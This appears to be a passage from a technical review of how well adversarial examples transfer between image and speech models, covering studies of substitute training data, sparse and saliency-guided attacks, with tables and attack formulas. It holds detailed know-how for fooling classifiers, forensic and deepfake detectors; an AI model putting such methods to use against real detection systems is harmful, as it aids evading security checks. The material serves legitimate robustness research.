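Two networks with the same architecture and training data still differ, because training starts from random weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* measured how much this difference affects transfer. The attacker had the target's training set, architecture and training method, and lacked only its weights. On MNIST, the attacker used one network as the substitute and targeted 100 others that differed from it only in their initial random weights. The attacker made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images. On average, only 8% of these examples fooled a given target, and 2% produced the same wrong answer as on the substitute. With larger networks on CIFAR-10, these rates were 36% and 23%.

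An attacker can therefore have the exact training set and still fail most of the time. The low rates are probably due in part to the attack, a version of HopSkipJump, which follows the boundary between two classes and produces examples that only just cross it. Papernot and colleagues used larger FGSM perturbations, which transferred far more often, even between MNIST networks that shared no training images. So the choice of attack can matter more than access to the target's training images.

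The type of target model also made a large difference. The MNIST examples that fooled 8% of the neural networks fooled 74% of random forests trained on the same data. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that forests are vulnerable to attacks that change almost every pixel.

Transfer rates also varied greatly from one image to another. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the rate was 18 percentage points across all examples, but only 2 points on average among examples made from the same image. A study that tests a few hundred images might get a noticeably different result with a different set of images.

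In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker had two substitutes that differed only in their initial weights. Matching examples from the two substitutes had the same untargeted result 80% of the time, mostly because many of them fooled no target model. Excluding those examples reduced the agreement to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted attacks.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* concludes that transfer attacks are of little use to an attacker who must succeed on the first attempt, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport. The low agreement on individual examples matters less when comparing datasets, because averages over many examples should be more stable. But if a study trains only one substitute on each dataset, some of the difference between datasets may be due to chance.

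### Two collections of photographs

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) used two separately collected datasets to train networks that detect edited photographs. One task was to recognise images shrunk to 80% of their original size, and the other was to recognise images smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it.

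For each task, Barni and colleagues trained one network on RAISE, which contains uncompressed photographs from three cameras, and another on VISION, which contains lightly compressed photographs from phones and tablets. Both networks had the same architecture and were trained on 200,000 small image patches per class. They differed only in their data and in the randomness of training. Barni and colleagues call transfer between such models cross-training transfer.

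They attacked 500 images in each test with JSMA and with I-FGSM, a version of FGSM that takes up to ten steps. Each attack had a stronger and a weaker setting, and fooled the network it was crafted on at least 98% of the time. The table shows how often the altered images also fooled the other network:

| Task | Attack | RAISE to VISION | VISION to RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | JSMA, stronger | 78.21% | 0% |
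| Resizing | JSMA, weaker | 11% | 0% |
| Resizing | I-FGSM, stronger | 69.23% | 0.21% |
| Resizing | I-FGSM, weaker | 4.91% | 0% |
| Median filter | JSMA, stronger | 1.22% | 1.01% |
| Median filter | JSMA, weaker | 0.20% | 0.81% |
| Median filter | I-FGSM, stronger | 84.52% | 94.15% |
| Median filter | I-FGSM, weaker | 4% | 7% |

For the resizing detectors, the stronger attacks usually transferred from RAISE to VISION but almost never from VISION to RAISE. The similarity of the two datasets cannot explain this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions. An attacker who knew only how closely their photographs resembled the target's could not have predicted whether the attack would succeed 78% of the time or never.

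One likely reason for the asymmetry is that the VISION network was easier to fool. JSMA stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. In the stronger setting, it changed pixels by an average of 0.07 brightness levels out of 255 to fool the RAISE resizing detector, but only 0.01 to fool the VISION one. The larger changes needed for the RAISE network could easily fool the VISION network too, but the smaller ones might be far too weak to transfer in the other direction.

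This cannot fully explain the I-FGSM results, because in its stronger setting the attack changed the average pixel by 2.53 levels in both transfer directions. But by the first-order formula, perturbations of the same size should do more damage to the target with the larger gradient. The median-filter results are consistent with this. JSMA needed changes of about the same size to fool either network, and transfer rates were similar in both directions.

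Barni and colleagues offer the more general explanation that the training data may affect which features a forensic network learns. They leave the details to future work.

They also tested a target with a different, deeper architecture, trained on RAISE. For resizing, a substitute also trained on RAISE fooled this target with at most 1.64% of its adversarial examples. That is much lower than the resizing success rate against the VISION network, where the substitute had the target's architecture but different training data. For median filtering, the stronger I-FGSM attack transferred 82.48% of the time when only the architecture differed, and 79.60% when the data differed too.

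Barni and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples generally do not transfer in image forensics, unlike in ordinary image recognition. Their high I-FGSM rates came from perturbations that left visible artefacts in smooth areas. They tested only two tasks and used one pair of networks for each comparison, so chance may have affected the exact rates. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 78% to 0%, especially since the gap appeared with both attacks. But forensic networks detect faint traces of processing, which may depend more on the camera than the shape of a cat or a car does, so the results may not apply to other kinds of classifier.

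### Partial overlap in examples and classes

Richards and colleagues gradually varied the overlap between the attacker's and the target's data. The substitute and the target each learned half of a dataset's classes from half as many images as the full training set. The researchers varied how many classes the two models shared and the percentage of training images they shared within those classes, from 0% to 100%. The amount of training data stayed the same, so more overlap did not mean more images.

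Both models used the same ResNet architecture, and the attacker made no queries. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small gradient steps and, after each one, trims the total perturbation back to the allowed size. It took 1,000 steps with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, which is very large for photographs. The researchers averaged five runs for each combination and calculated the correlation between attack success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means that success rose consistently as the overlap increased, and −1 means that it fell consistently.

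| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Attacks tended to succeed less often when the models shared more training images on CIFAR-10 or more classes on CIFAR-100. Success did not always change smoothly with overlap. On Mini-ImageNet, the success rate was 35% when the models shared half the classes and three quarters of the images, higher than for any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues have no established theory to explain these patterns, because an attack between models with different classes involves both adversarial examples and the separate problem of how a model responds to inputs unlike its training data.

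Sharing data may help the attacker, since success rose quite consistently with the share of common images on both datasets with 100 classes. However, a correlation of 0.8 could describe a small benefit, because correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large. Even with no images in common, the attacker had new samples from the same distribution, which is the second of the four levels of data knowledge. The experiment therefore compares having the exact training set with having other images from the same source, and does not test an attacker who collects photographs elsewhere.

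Varying how many classes the models share better represents an attacker who has only related data. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the main effect of sharing fewer classes was that results varied more between runs. Such an attacker might do well on average but could not rely on doing well in any single attempt.

### Making the attack more predictable

Richards and colleagues developed a masked version of PGD to reduce this uncertainty. The ordinary attack may rely on two classes that the substitute easily confuses, such as similar breeds of dog. If the target has a class for only one of those breeds, the perturbation may have no effect. To prevent this, the masked attack hides a random selection of the substitute's output classes while it computes a gradient step. Each round uses 100 different masks and averages the resulting perturbations, so a perturbation that works only when one particular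 class is unmasked contributes little.

With masking, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on success for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success increased steadily with the proportion of shared images. This is the clearest evidence in the study that having the target's exact training images helps, because masking removed most of the variation due to different classes.

Masking also lets attackers estimate their chances of success in advance. They can train two models of their own that share few classes and no images, run the masked attack from one to the other, and treat the result as a rough lower limit. This experimental estimate is not guaranteed to hold, and it assumes that the real target resembles the attacker's own test model. The method is also slow, and the masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU hours. On the full ImageNet dataset, the computing time limited the researchers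 to one run of a few combinations, which showed the same general trend with more variation.

An attacker can sometimes produce a chosen wrong answer even if the two models have no classes in common. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) tested this with networks trained on separate groups of ImageNet classes. The attacker picks a class the substitute knows as a stand-in for the class they want the target to return. The table shows average targeted success against six target networks, for a standard gradient attack with momentum and for FDA, an attack that manipulates the features inside the substitute instead of its final outputs:

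| Class wanted from the target | Stand-in class | Momentum attack | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Spider | Beetle | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 3.0% | 6.3% |

The attacker did not need data for the target class, but did need a suitable stand-in. Using boats instead of trains as the stand-in cut FDA's targeted success from 44.8% to 6.3%. Untargeted success fell less, with the same FDA examples making the attacked models give some wrong answer 60.8% of the time with trains and 48.0% with boats.

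### Data source, architecture and class balance

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, compared the effect of different training data with the effects of other mismatches. They took up the problem when they were trying to attack commercial systems and realised they didn't know what data to train a substitute on. DUMB refers to dataset sources, model architecture and balance (the proportion of training examples in each class). Each can match or differ between the substitute and the target, which gives eight combinations.

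The test bed has three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one dataset through Google's image search and another through Bing's, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures by hand and by software, and kept 10,000 images per dataset. They trained three architectures on each dataset at four levels of class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80, for a total of 72 models. They tested seven optimisation-based attacks and six simple image transformations, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square.

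The best attack was TI-FGSM, which was designed to transfer. For men and women, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight combinations. The optimisation attacks generally worked best when the models had the same architecture, even if their data came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, many failed almost completely. In this test, knowing the architecture helped the attacker more than having data from the same source.

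Simple transformations, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it, often did as well as the optimisation attacks when architectures differed. They require no substitute model or training data. Across all eight combinations, a transformation beat an optimisation attack in 79 of 336 comparisons for bikes and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. Most of these wins came when the architectures differed.

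Class balance had a large effect in the task of classifying men and women. When men made up 20% of the target's training images, TI-FGSM reliably made the target misclassify pictures of men, whatever the balance of the attacker's data. Making it misclassify pictures of women was extremely difficult. This is probably because a model trained on few examples of a class is less likely to predict that class. The effect could help attackers in security applications if the class they want to disguise, such as malware, is rare in the target's training data.

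Alecci and colleagues conclude that creating one's own substitute data may make an attack less effective, but their evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of architecture. Their detailed analysis covered only models trained on different sources, comparing attacks from Bing to Google with attacks from Google to Bing. On the men and women task, attacks on the Google models worked better, and those models were also less accurate. This asymmetry resembles the one Barni and colleagues found, but it does not show how much less successful attackers are when their data comes from a different source than the target's. That would require a comparison with attackers who used the same source.

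The two sources were also fairly similar. Both came from web image searches for the same subjects, the same people cleaned them by the same rules, and the two search engines may have returned some of the same pictures. Alecci and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaning could hide differences between a real attacker's data and the target's. They also allowed strong perturbations and tested only two-class tasks.

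In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the same framework to five detectors of manipulated faces. With PGD, 89.8% of attacks transferred between different detectors when the altered images came from FaceForensics++, the detectors' training dataset, and 66.7% when they came from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. Serrano and colleagues infer that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution, but the study's design does not test this.

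However, all the substitutes and targets were trained on FaceForensics++, so the attacker's substitute always shared the target's training dataset. Only the attacked images changed. Success also fell from 99.6% to 65.1% when the researchers attacked each detector directly, so a difference between the substitute's and the target's training data cannot explain the fall. The results show that the same attack can work less well on unfamiliar images, which is a separate issue from the attacker's knowledge of the training data.

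### Adversarially trained targets

How closely the attacker's data matches the defender's may also affect how well defences work. Richards and colleagues repeated their Mini-ImageNet experiment after adversarially training both the substitute and the target. The target was less accurate under attack than an ordinary target at every level of overlap, by up to 5.9 percentage points, even though adversarial training is meant to make it more accurate. The difference tended to be larger when the models had fewer classes in common, and was almost unrelated to how many images they shared.

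Part of the explanation is that adversarial training made the target less accurate on unaltered images. If success is measured by the fall in accuracy, the attacks were less successful against adversarially trained targets, though adversarial training helped less than the researchers had expected. They suggest that it protects a model mainly against the perturbations used in training, which depend on the model's own data and classes. An attacker with different classes may produce kinds of perturbations that the target was not trained on.

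The attacker's substitute may also have become more effective. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained substitutes transfer particularly well, especially to targets that were also adversarially trained. Because Richards and colleagues changed both models together, their experiment cannot separate the effect of a weaker defence from that of a stronger attack.

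In *DUMB and DUMBer*, the successor to the DUMB study, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem. They kept the same tasks and image sources but tested targets trained in ten ways, nine of which added altered images. They crafted all the gradient attacks on substitutes with ordinary training, so any change in success would come from the target. Their test bed covers 240 target configurations and more than 130,000 evaluations.

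Serrano and colleagues also used only substitutes with ordinary training, and their results support the idea that adversarial training is less useful on unfamiliar data. On the familiar dataset, FaceForensics++, training the targets on FGSM examples cut the average success rate of three attacks transferred between different detectors from 68.7% to 37.1%. On Celeb-DF-V2, which was unfamiliar, the same training raised the success rate from 55.8% to 66.0%, even though it slightly improved the detectors' performance on unaltered images. The most varied training, with three attacks and all five detectors as substitutes, reduced success to 6.2% on FaceForensics++ but left it at 57.0% on Celeb-DF-V2.

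### Separating the effect of data from chance

The clearest recent measurement of what the target's own data are worth comes from speech recognition. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, studied systems that a developer makes by fine-tuning, which means taking a public model that can already transcribe speech and training it further on private recordings. They compared four attackers with increasing knowledge of a target that used their new defence:

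- The first attacker has only the public base model.
- The second also knows the defence, and uses it to fine-tune a substitute on audiobook recordings.
- The third fine-tunes a substitute in the same way on the target's own training data, so that it differs from the target only in the randomness of training.
- The fourth has the target's weights.

The target's data came from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that many volunteers read aloud in varied recording conditions. The audiobooks have fewer speakers and cleaner sound. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct transcript in words. A higher rate means a more successful attack. Whisper and Wav2Vec2 are the public base models.

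| Attacker's knowledge | Polish, Whisper | Polish, Wav2Vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Base model only | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Defence and audiobooks | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Defence and target's data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Target's weights | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

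Training the substitute on audiobooks instead of the target's data lowered the error rate by about 4.5 percentage points in all four cases. Using a substitute trained on the target's data instead of the target itself lowered it by 7.6 to 9.3 points, so lacking the exact weights weakened the attack about twice as much as lacking the right data. The attacker with audiobooks still caused 63% to 71% of the increase in errors that an attacker with the target's weights could cause. The effect of the data was much more consistent than in the experiments by Richards and colleagues, but Nafez and colleagues compared only two datasets rather than many degrees of overlap.

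These results apply to an attacker who already knows a great deal. The substitute and the target started from the same public model, so they had much in common before fine-tuning. The attacker also knew exactly how the developer had trained the target and had plenty of recordings in the right language. Two models trained from scratch on different data could differ much more.

When the target had no defence, the attacker did not need to train a substitute. Nafez and colleagues crafted perturbations on the public base models and applied them to ordinary fine-tuned versions, which raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% across four base models and three languages. The attacker had none of the developer's recordings and made no queries, but knew which public model the developer had started from. Keeping the fine-tuning data secret therefore offers little protection for such systems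 if the attacker can identify the base model.

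## Experiments on saliency guidance and transfer

An attack that changes only the features a saliency map ranks highest will transfer well only if the substitute model ranks those features correctly. Researchers have tested whether this dependence harms transfer, using JSMA on handwritten digits and newer attacks on photographs.

### JSMA on substitute models

Papernot and colleagues tried JSMA on the MNIST substitutes they had used to compare architectures. The attack kept raising pixels after its first success until it had changed a fixed share of the image. The average transfer rate across the substitutes was 14.70% when that share was 7.14% (56 of the 784 pixels) and 55.53% when it was 28.57% (224 pixels).

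Most of those pixels were probably unnecessary for fooling the substitute. In the original JSMA experiment, successful attacks changed about 32 pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues explain that further changes make the substitute more confident in its wrong answer and the target more likely to misclassify the image. An attacker who stops as soon as the substitute misclassifies the image would probably do worse than 14.70%.

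The extra changes make the attack easier to see. In the earlier reading test, people correctly read only 71% of digits with more than 14.29% of their pixels changed. So some of the images behind the 55.53% figure were probably too damaged to count as adversarial examples.

The transfer rate also depended on the size of each change. With 39.80% of the pixels changed, reducing each change from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved the rate.

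Papernot and colleagues compared JSMA with FGSM at equal total change, counting a shift of 0.4 in every pixel the same as a shift of 1 in 40% of the pixels. The two attacks had similar transfer rates, with JSMA doing better on some substitutes and FGSM on others. JSMA's 55.53% was not far below FGSM's average of about 60% at an ε of 0.4, and JSMA used less than three quarters as much total change. On MNIST, concentrating the change on salient pixels did not noticeably harm transfer as long as larger changes made up for the smaller number of pixels.

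### Few pixels or too little change

Barni and colleagues, by contrast, found that JSMA usually transferred worse than I-FGSM in tests on detectors of edited photographs. They suggest that JSMA may overfit the substitute because it changes only the few pixels to which that network is most sensitive. One of their results does not fit this explanation, because the stronger JSMA attack transferred more often than the stronger I-FGSM attack from the RAISE to the VISION resizing detector.

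Their comparison also did not hold the total change constant. In the median-filter test, the stronger I-FGSM changed the average pixel roughly 80 times as much as the stronger JSMA did. The weaker I-FGSM made changes about a tenth as large as the stronger version's, and it rarely transferred either. Much of JSMA's disadvantage could therefore come from changing the images too little overall.

In the resizing test from RAISE to VISION, the stronger JSMA attack transferred much more often than the weaker I-FGSM attack, even though the I-FGSM attack changed the average pixel by nearly four times as much.

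### Sparse attacks on larger networks

JSMA is too slow for large photographs, so the evidence there comes from faster attacks that also change few pixels. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, compared four of them, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the substitute:

- PGD₀ takes gradient steps and then cuts the perturbation back to the permitted number of pixels.
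- sPGD, which Zhong and Liu (2024) introduced in *Sparse-PGD*, adjusts both the size of every pixel's change and a score for every pixel, and applies the changes only at the highest-scoring pixels. If the selection stops changing before the attack succeeds, it resets the scores at random.
- SparseFool moves the image towards a flat approximation of the class boundary.
- GreedyFool uses the gradient to add the most influential pixels, then removes those it does not need.

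The attacks changed between 10% and 13% of the pixels on average, and changed no colour value by more than 10 levels out of 255. Song and Jung counted success only among images that the target model had classified correctly before the attack. Every attack fooled the ResNet-50 at least 99.95% of the time. On five other convolutional networks, a version of sPGD had the highest average success rate, 20.27%. On five transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, no attack averaged more than 6.93%.

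Sparsity may not be the cause of these low rates. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark review by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), reports results for I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 substitute. This attack could change every pixel by up to 16 levels, so its maximum total change was about sixteen times that of the sparse attacks. It still fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time and Inception-v3 17.7%, compared with best rates of 21.98% and 10.09% for the four sparse attacks. The two studies used different test images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that following one substitute's gradient on one image transfers poorly even when the attacker can change every pixel.

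### Trained generators of sparse perturbations

He, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, tried to reduce this overfitting by learning from many images. Their method, TSAA, trains a generator, a network that receives an image and returns a perturbation in a single pass. The perturbation is the product of two outputs:

δ = r ⊙ m

Here r gives the size of the change at each pixel, m is a mask that contains 1 for every pixel the attack will change and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The generator first compresses the image into a short code. One branch then turns the code into r and another turns it into m. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

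L = L_adv + λₛ · ‖m‖₁ + λ_q · ‖ϱ − m‖₂

L_adv is the gap between the substitute's logit for the correct class and its highest other logit, so reducing it pushes the substitute towards a mistake. The middle term penalises the number of changed pixels. The last term pushes the values of ϱ, the mask before rounding, towards the ends of their range, 0 and 1. Rounding has no useful derivative, so during training the method rounds each value only half the time and learns from the values it leaves unrounded.

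He and colleagues trained the generator on the whole ImageNet training set. For comparison, they also trained a separate generator for each test image on that image alone. The table shows how often the attacks fooled each network when Inception-v3 was the substitute and there was no limit on the size of each change:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Inception-v3 (substitute) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
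|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool, stopping at first success | 0.11% | 100% | 2.16% | 5.38% | 1.38% |
| GreedyFool, continuing | 0.67% | 100% | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| PGD₀ | 0.56% | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| Generator, trained on one image | 0.47% | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |
| Generator, trained on ImageNet | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

Like JSMA on MNIST, GreedyFool transferred much better when it continued past its first success. The generator trained on ImageNet fooled the substitute less often than the single-image generators did, but fooled the other networks much more often. This supports the view that attacks tailored to one image overfit the substitute. But the single-image generators did far better than PGD₀ on the other networks, so training on many images explains only part of the improvement.

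The generator was not always better. When the substitute was ResNet-50 and the target was Inception-v3, it succeeded 25.90% of the time, compared with 29.12% for GreedyFool. Targeted attacks remained difficult. When He and colleagues tried to make other networks classify images as "bubble", the generator succeeded at most 10.38% of the time, and for "vulture" at most 0.40%.

He and colleagues also varied the number of changed pixels while limiting each change to 10 levels. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, success against ResNet-50 fell as the perturbation became sparser:

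| Pixels changed | Success against ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| 39.26% | 86.84% |
| 27.54% | 70.90% |
| 14.47% | 45.32% |
| 7.98% | 32.82% |

Two earlier generators that changed almost every pixel succeeded 82.42% and 88.96% of the time, so an attacker can leave more than half of the pixels alone and lose little success. If the attacker changes still fewer pixels, transfer drops quickly when the size of each change is capped. Without the cap, changing only 0.46% of the pixels worked 63.76% of the time, even though the maximum total change was slightly smaller than that of the 14.47% version. As on MNIST, changing few pixels reduced success much less when the attacker could change them a lot.

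Like Song and Jung, He and colleagues trained their generators on ImageNet, the benchmark for which the target networks were built. The attacker in both studies therefore has the exact training set, the best of the four levels of data knowledge. Neither study trained a sparse generator on photographs from another source, so the results do not show whether other images would have worked as well.

### A feature-importance mask and density control

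A later generator, EGS-TSSA, adds a form of saliency guidance to TSAA. It uses a mask that allows changes only in regions containing features important for the classification. It identifies these regions from the substitute's internal feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly part of a network responds at each position in the image. When Song and Jung trained both generators to change about 10% of the pixels, the mask raised the average success rate from 25.23% to 29.24% on convolutional networks and from 7.48% to 8.87% on transformers.

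This looks like evidence that saliency helps transfer, but the benefit disappeared when they improved the training method. The weight on sparsity in a generator's loss, λ, affects how many pixels the generator changes, but the developer cannot predict the number in advance. Song and Jung's density feedback control adjusts λ after each pass through the training data:

e = (ρ − ρ*) / ρ*

v_new = (1 − c) · v + κ · e

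λ_new = max(0, λ + v_new)

Here ρ is the average share of pixels the generator changed, ρ* is the share the attacker wants, and e is the relative error. The constant κ sets the size of each adjustment to λ, and v carries over part of the previous adjustment unless c is 1. Suppose c and κ are both 1, λ is 3 and the attacker wants to change 10% of pixels. If the generator changes 15%, the error is 0.5 and λ rises to 3.5. If it changes 5%, λ falls to 2.5 and the generator can change more pixels.

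Song and Jung applied the control to TSAA, to the masked version and to GPG, a generator that learns to imitate perturbations made by PGD for particular classes. All of them changed between 10% and 12% of pixels on average:

| Generator | Convolutional networks, fixed λ | Convolutional networks, controlled λ | Transformers, fixed λ | Transformers, controlled λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA, no mask | 25.23% | 40.83% | 7.48% | 12.65% |
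| EGS-TSSA, with mask | 29.24% | 29.54% | 8.87% | 8.47% |
| GPG | 32.99% | 42.09% | 9.08% | 13.45% |

Density control greatly improved the generator without a mask but barely affected the one with a mask. To find out why, Song and Jung repeated the evaluation, counting an attack as successful only if it changed at most 10% of the image's pixels. With a fixed λ, the mask raised TSAA's average success across all ten targets by 3.07 percentage points. Of this gain, 2.14 points came from more images meeting the 10% limit, not from more effective changes.

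With density control, adding the mask lowered success by 6.76 points, of which 5.20 came from lower success on the same images. The mask no longer helped with the number of pixels, but it still restricted their location. Song and Jung examined the perturbations before masking and found that density control had made them more effective only outside the permitted region, where the mask then deleted the changes. The regions that mattered most to the substitute therefore left out changes that would have helped fool other networks.

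The generators' measured success rates were also much lower under the strict limit. With a fixed λ, TSAA succeeded 6.41% of the time and GPG 7.95%, compared with 13.60% for sPGD, because more than 60% of each generator's perturbations changed too many pixels. Density control raised TSAA's success rate to 15.72% and GPG's to 13.74%.

The choice of pixels still matters. Song and Jung tracked the pixels that the GPG generator stopped using from one round of training to the next. With a fixed λ, while density was nearly constant, restoring those pixels raised success by an average of 5.9 points more than adding the same number of random pixels. In the runs with density control, adding random pixels lowered success. A good selection of pixels therefore improves transfer, but these generators learned their selection from many images rather than taking it from one network's saliency map.

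The improvement varied by target. With density control, TSAA's success rate rose from 32.30% to 75.33% against Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the substitute, but fell from 13.47% to 11.92% against Inception-v3. Song and Jung tested only one substitute, one density and one dataset, so the results might differ with another mask or substitute.

### Weighting pixels by saliency

An attack can use saliency without limiting itself to a few pixels. One approach is to change salient pixels more than others. Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MS-GAGA*, do this in an attack on detectors of AI-generated images of people. They first compute a map from the substitute's loss gradient:

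M = |∇ₓ J(x, y)|

They then multiply each step of the attack by this map:

x_new = x_current + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x_current, y)) ⊙ M

The sign gives the direction of each pixel's change, as in FGSM, and α is the basic step size. A pixel with a map value of 0.8 changes eight times as much as one with a value of 0.1. Unlike the map in JSMA, this map does not depend on a particular wrong class and does not have to exclude any pixels.

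Ho and colleagues combined this attack with a second one that does not use saliency, and also tested each separately. The targets were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and the test set contained 1,403 generated images. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, a score that compares the structure of two images and is 100 when they are identical:

| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Success against DenseNet-121 | Average SSIM |
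|---|---|---|---|
| With saliency weights | 43.8% | 35.1% | 82.1 |
| Without saliency weights | 98.2% | 97.6% | 67.5 |

The attack with saliency weights produced images closer to the originals but transferred much less often. This does not establish that saliency caused the difference, because the other attack also used momentum, randomly resized inputs, an ensemble of substitutes and a search for a sufficiently large perturbation, and it adjusted each image's contrast and brightness. A fair test would run the same attack with and without the saliency map at equal SSIM.

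The combined method reached 99.6% and 98.8%, but it chose between the two altered images partly by checking which one fooled the black-box detectors. Those figures therefore do not measure transfer alone.

### Using the regions a model ignores

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use saliency in the opposite way. They noticed that convolutional networks and transformers often rely on different parts of an image. When they replaced the region most important to a ResNet-18 with random noise, accuracy fell by up to 30% for other convolutional networks but by less than 10% for transformers. An attack that focuses on the ResNet's important region may therefore miss what a transformer uses.

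Their attack, NAMEA, finds important regions with Grad-CAM, a method originally designed to explain a classifier's decisions. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from one layer and combines them:

H = max(0, Σ a_c · A_c)

The weight a_c is the average derivative of the correct class's logit with respect to the values in feature map c. H is therefore large where the network has detected patterns that support the correct class. NAMEA enlarges H to the size of the image and sets a mask, M, to 1 where H is at least 0.6 and to 0 elsewhere.

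Each round of the attack has three stages:

1. Take several small gradient steps on the whole image, using a randomly chosen substitute for each, and keep the last gradient, g₁.
2. Repeat this on a second copy of the image, but replace each substitute's important region with random noise before computing the gradient. Keep the last gradient, g₂.
3. Combine the gradients as g = g₁ + g₂ ⊙ (1 − M) and use the result to update the adversarial example.

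The first gradient covers the whole image, so the perturbation is not sparse. The second adds information about how the substitutes classify the image when the parts that normally determine their output are hidden, and the mask confines this gradient to the remaining regions.

Zou and colleagues used two small transformers and two convolutional networks as substitutes and attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels. They compared NAMEA with two recent ensemble attacks. AdaEA reduces disagreement between the substitutes' gradients, while SMER makes more use of their differences. With I-FGSM as the basic attack, the average success rates were:

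| Attack | Nine transformers | Eight convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEA | 30.8% | 41.6% |
| SMER | 32.6% | 38.7% |
| NAMEA | 46.7% | 51.0% |

Across the main tests, NAMEA beat AdaEA by an average of 15.0 percentage points and SMER by 9.6. Its lead over SMER fell to about 5 points when the basic attack also used momentum and randomly resized inputs, which already make an attack less dependent on how one model processes an image.

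Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the ignored regions contribute to the attack's success. Leaving out the second stage reduced average success by 9.2 points, and leaving out the first reduced it by 7.4. Success also fell when the researchers replaced the ignored regions in the second stage with important regions or random patches, though these versions combined the gradients slightly differently. The results agree with Song and Jung's finding that confining an attack to one model's important regions can discard changes that would work on other models.

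### Disrupting important features inside the network

Saliency can also identify which internal features of the substitute to disrupt. These features are values the network computes in its middle layers, such as a response to fur or wheels. The attacker chooses the perturbation that most disrupts the identified features, and this perturbation can change every pixel.

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) works this way. It minimises a weighted sum of the features in one middle layer:

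minimise Σ wᵢ · Fᵢ(x + δ)

Fᵢ(x + δ) is the value of feature i for the altered image, and wᵢ is the feature's importance. To find wᵢ, the attacker makes several copies of the original image, randomly hides parts of each, and averages the gradients with respect to feature i. A feature with a large positive weight supports the correct class, so the attack tries to weaken it. Averaging over partly hidden copies is meant to favour features of the object itself over details that one network happens to respond to.

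Other attacks measure importance differently. The attention-guided transfer attack (ATA) adds a loss term that makes the substitute's Grad-CAM map for the altered image differ from its map for the original. The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) estimates how much each internal neuron contributes to the output by adding up its effect along a path of inputs, then suppresses the neurons that contribute most.

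The review by Wang and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions, using 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 substitute and a limit of 16 levels on the change to each colour value. It averaged success rates over eight ordinary networks, including the substitute, and five defences. The baseline, MI-FGSM, averaged 38.3%. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM by carrying over part of the previous gradients at each step. The feature-based attacks generally used MI-FGSM too, so the comparison mainly tests whether their objectives are better than the ordinary loss.

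Of the three saliency-based objectives, ATA did worse than the baseline, and FIA and NAA roughly matched it. FIA beat the baseline on all three of the other convolutional networks but did slightly worse on two of the four transformers. One would expect this if importance measured on a convolutional network is a better guide to similar networks than to very different ones.

Better ways of estimating importance made a large difference. The random patch attack keeps FIA's general approach but hides patches of several sizes when it computes the weights, and it averaged about 60%. The best method in this category, the black-box feature-driven attack (BFA), averaged about 71%. BFA computes its weights from the partly altered images produced during an attack, and treats features that support the correct class differently from those that count against it. Wang and colleagues attribute its success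 to suppressing features specific to the substitute and strengthening features shared by other networks.

Wang and colleagues also tested the learnable patch-wise mask. While the attacker computes the gradient, the mask hides regions of the input that are important mainly to the substitute. It helped much less, averaging 39.7%, barely above the baseline.

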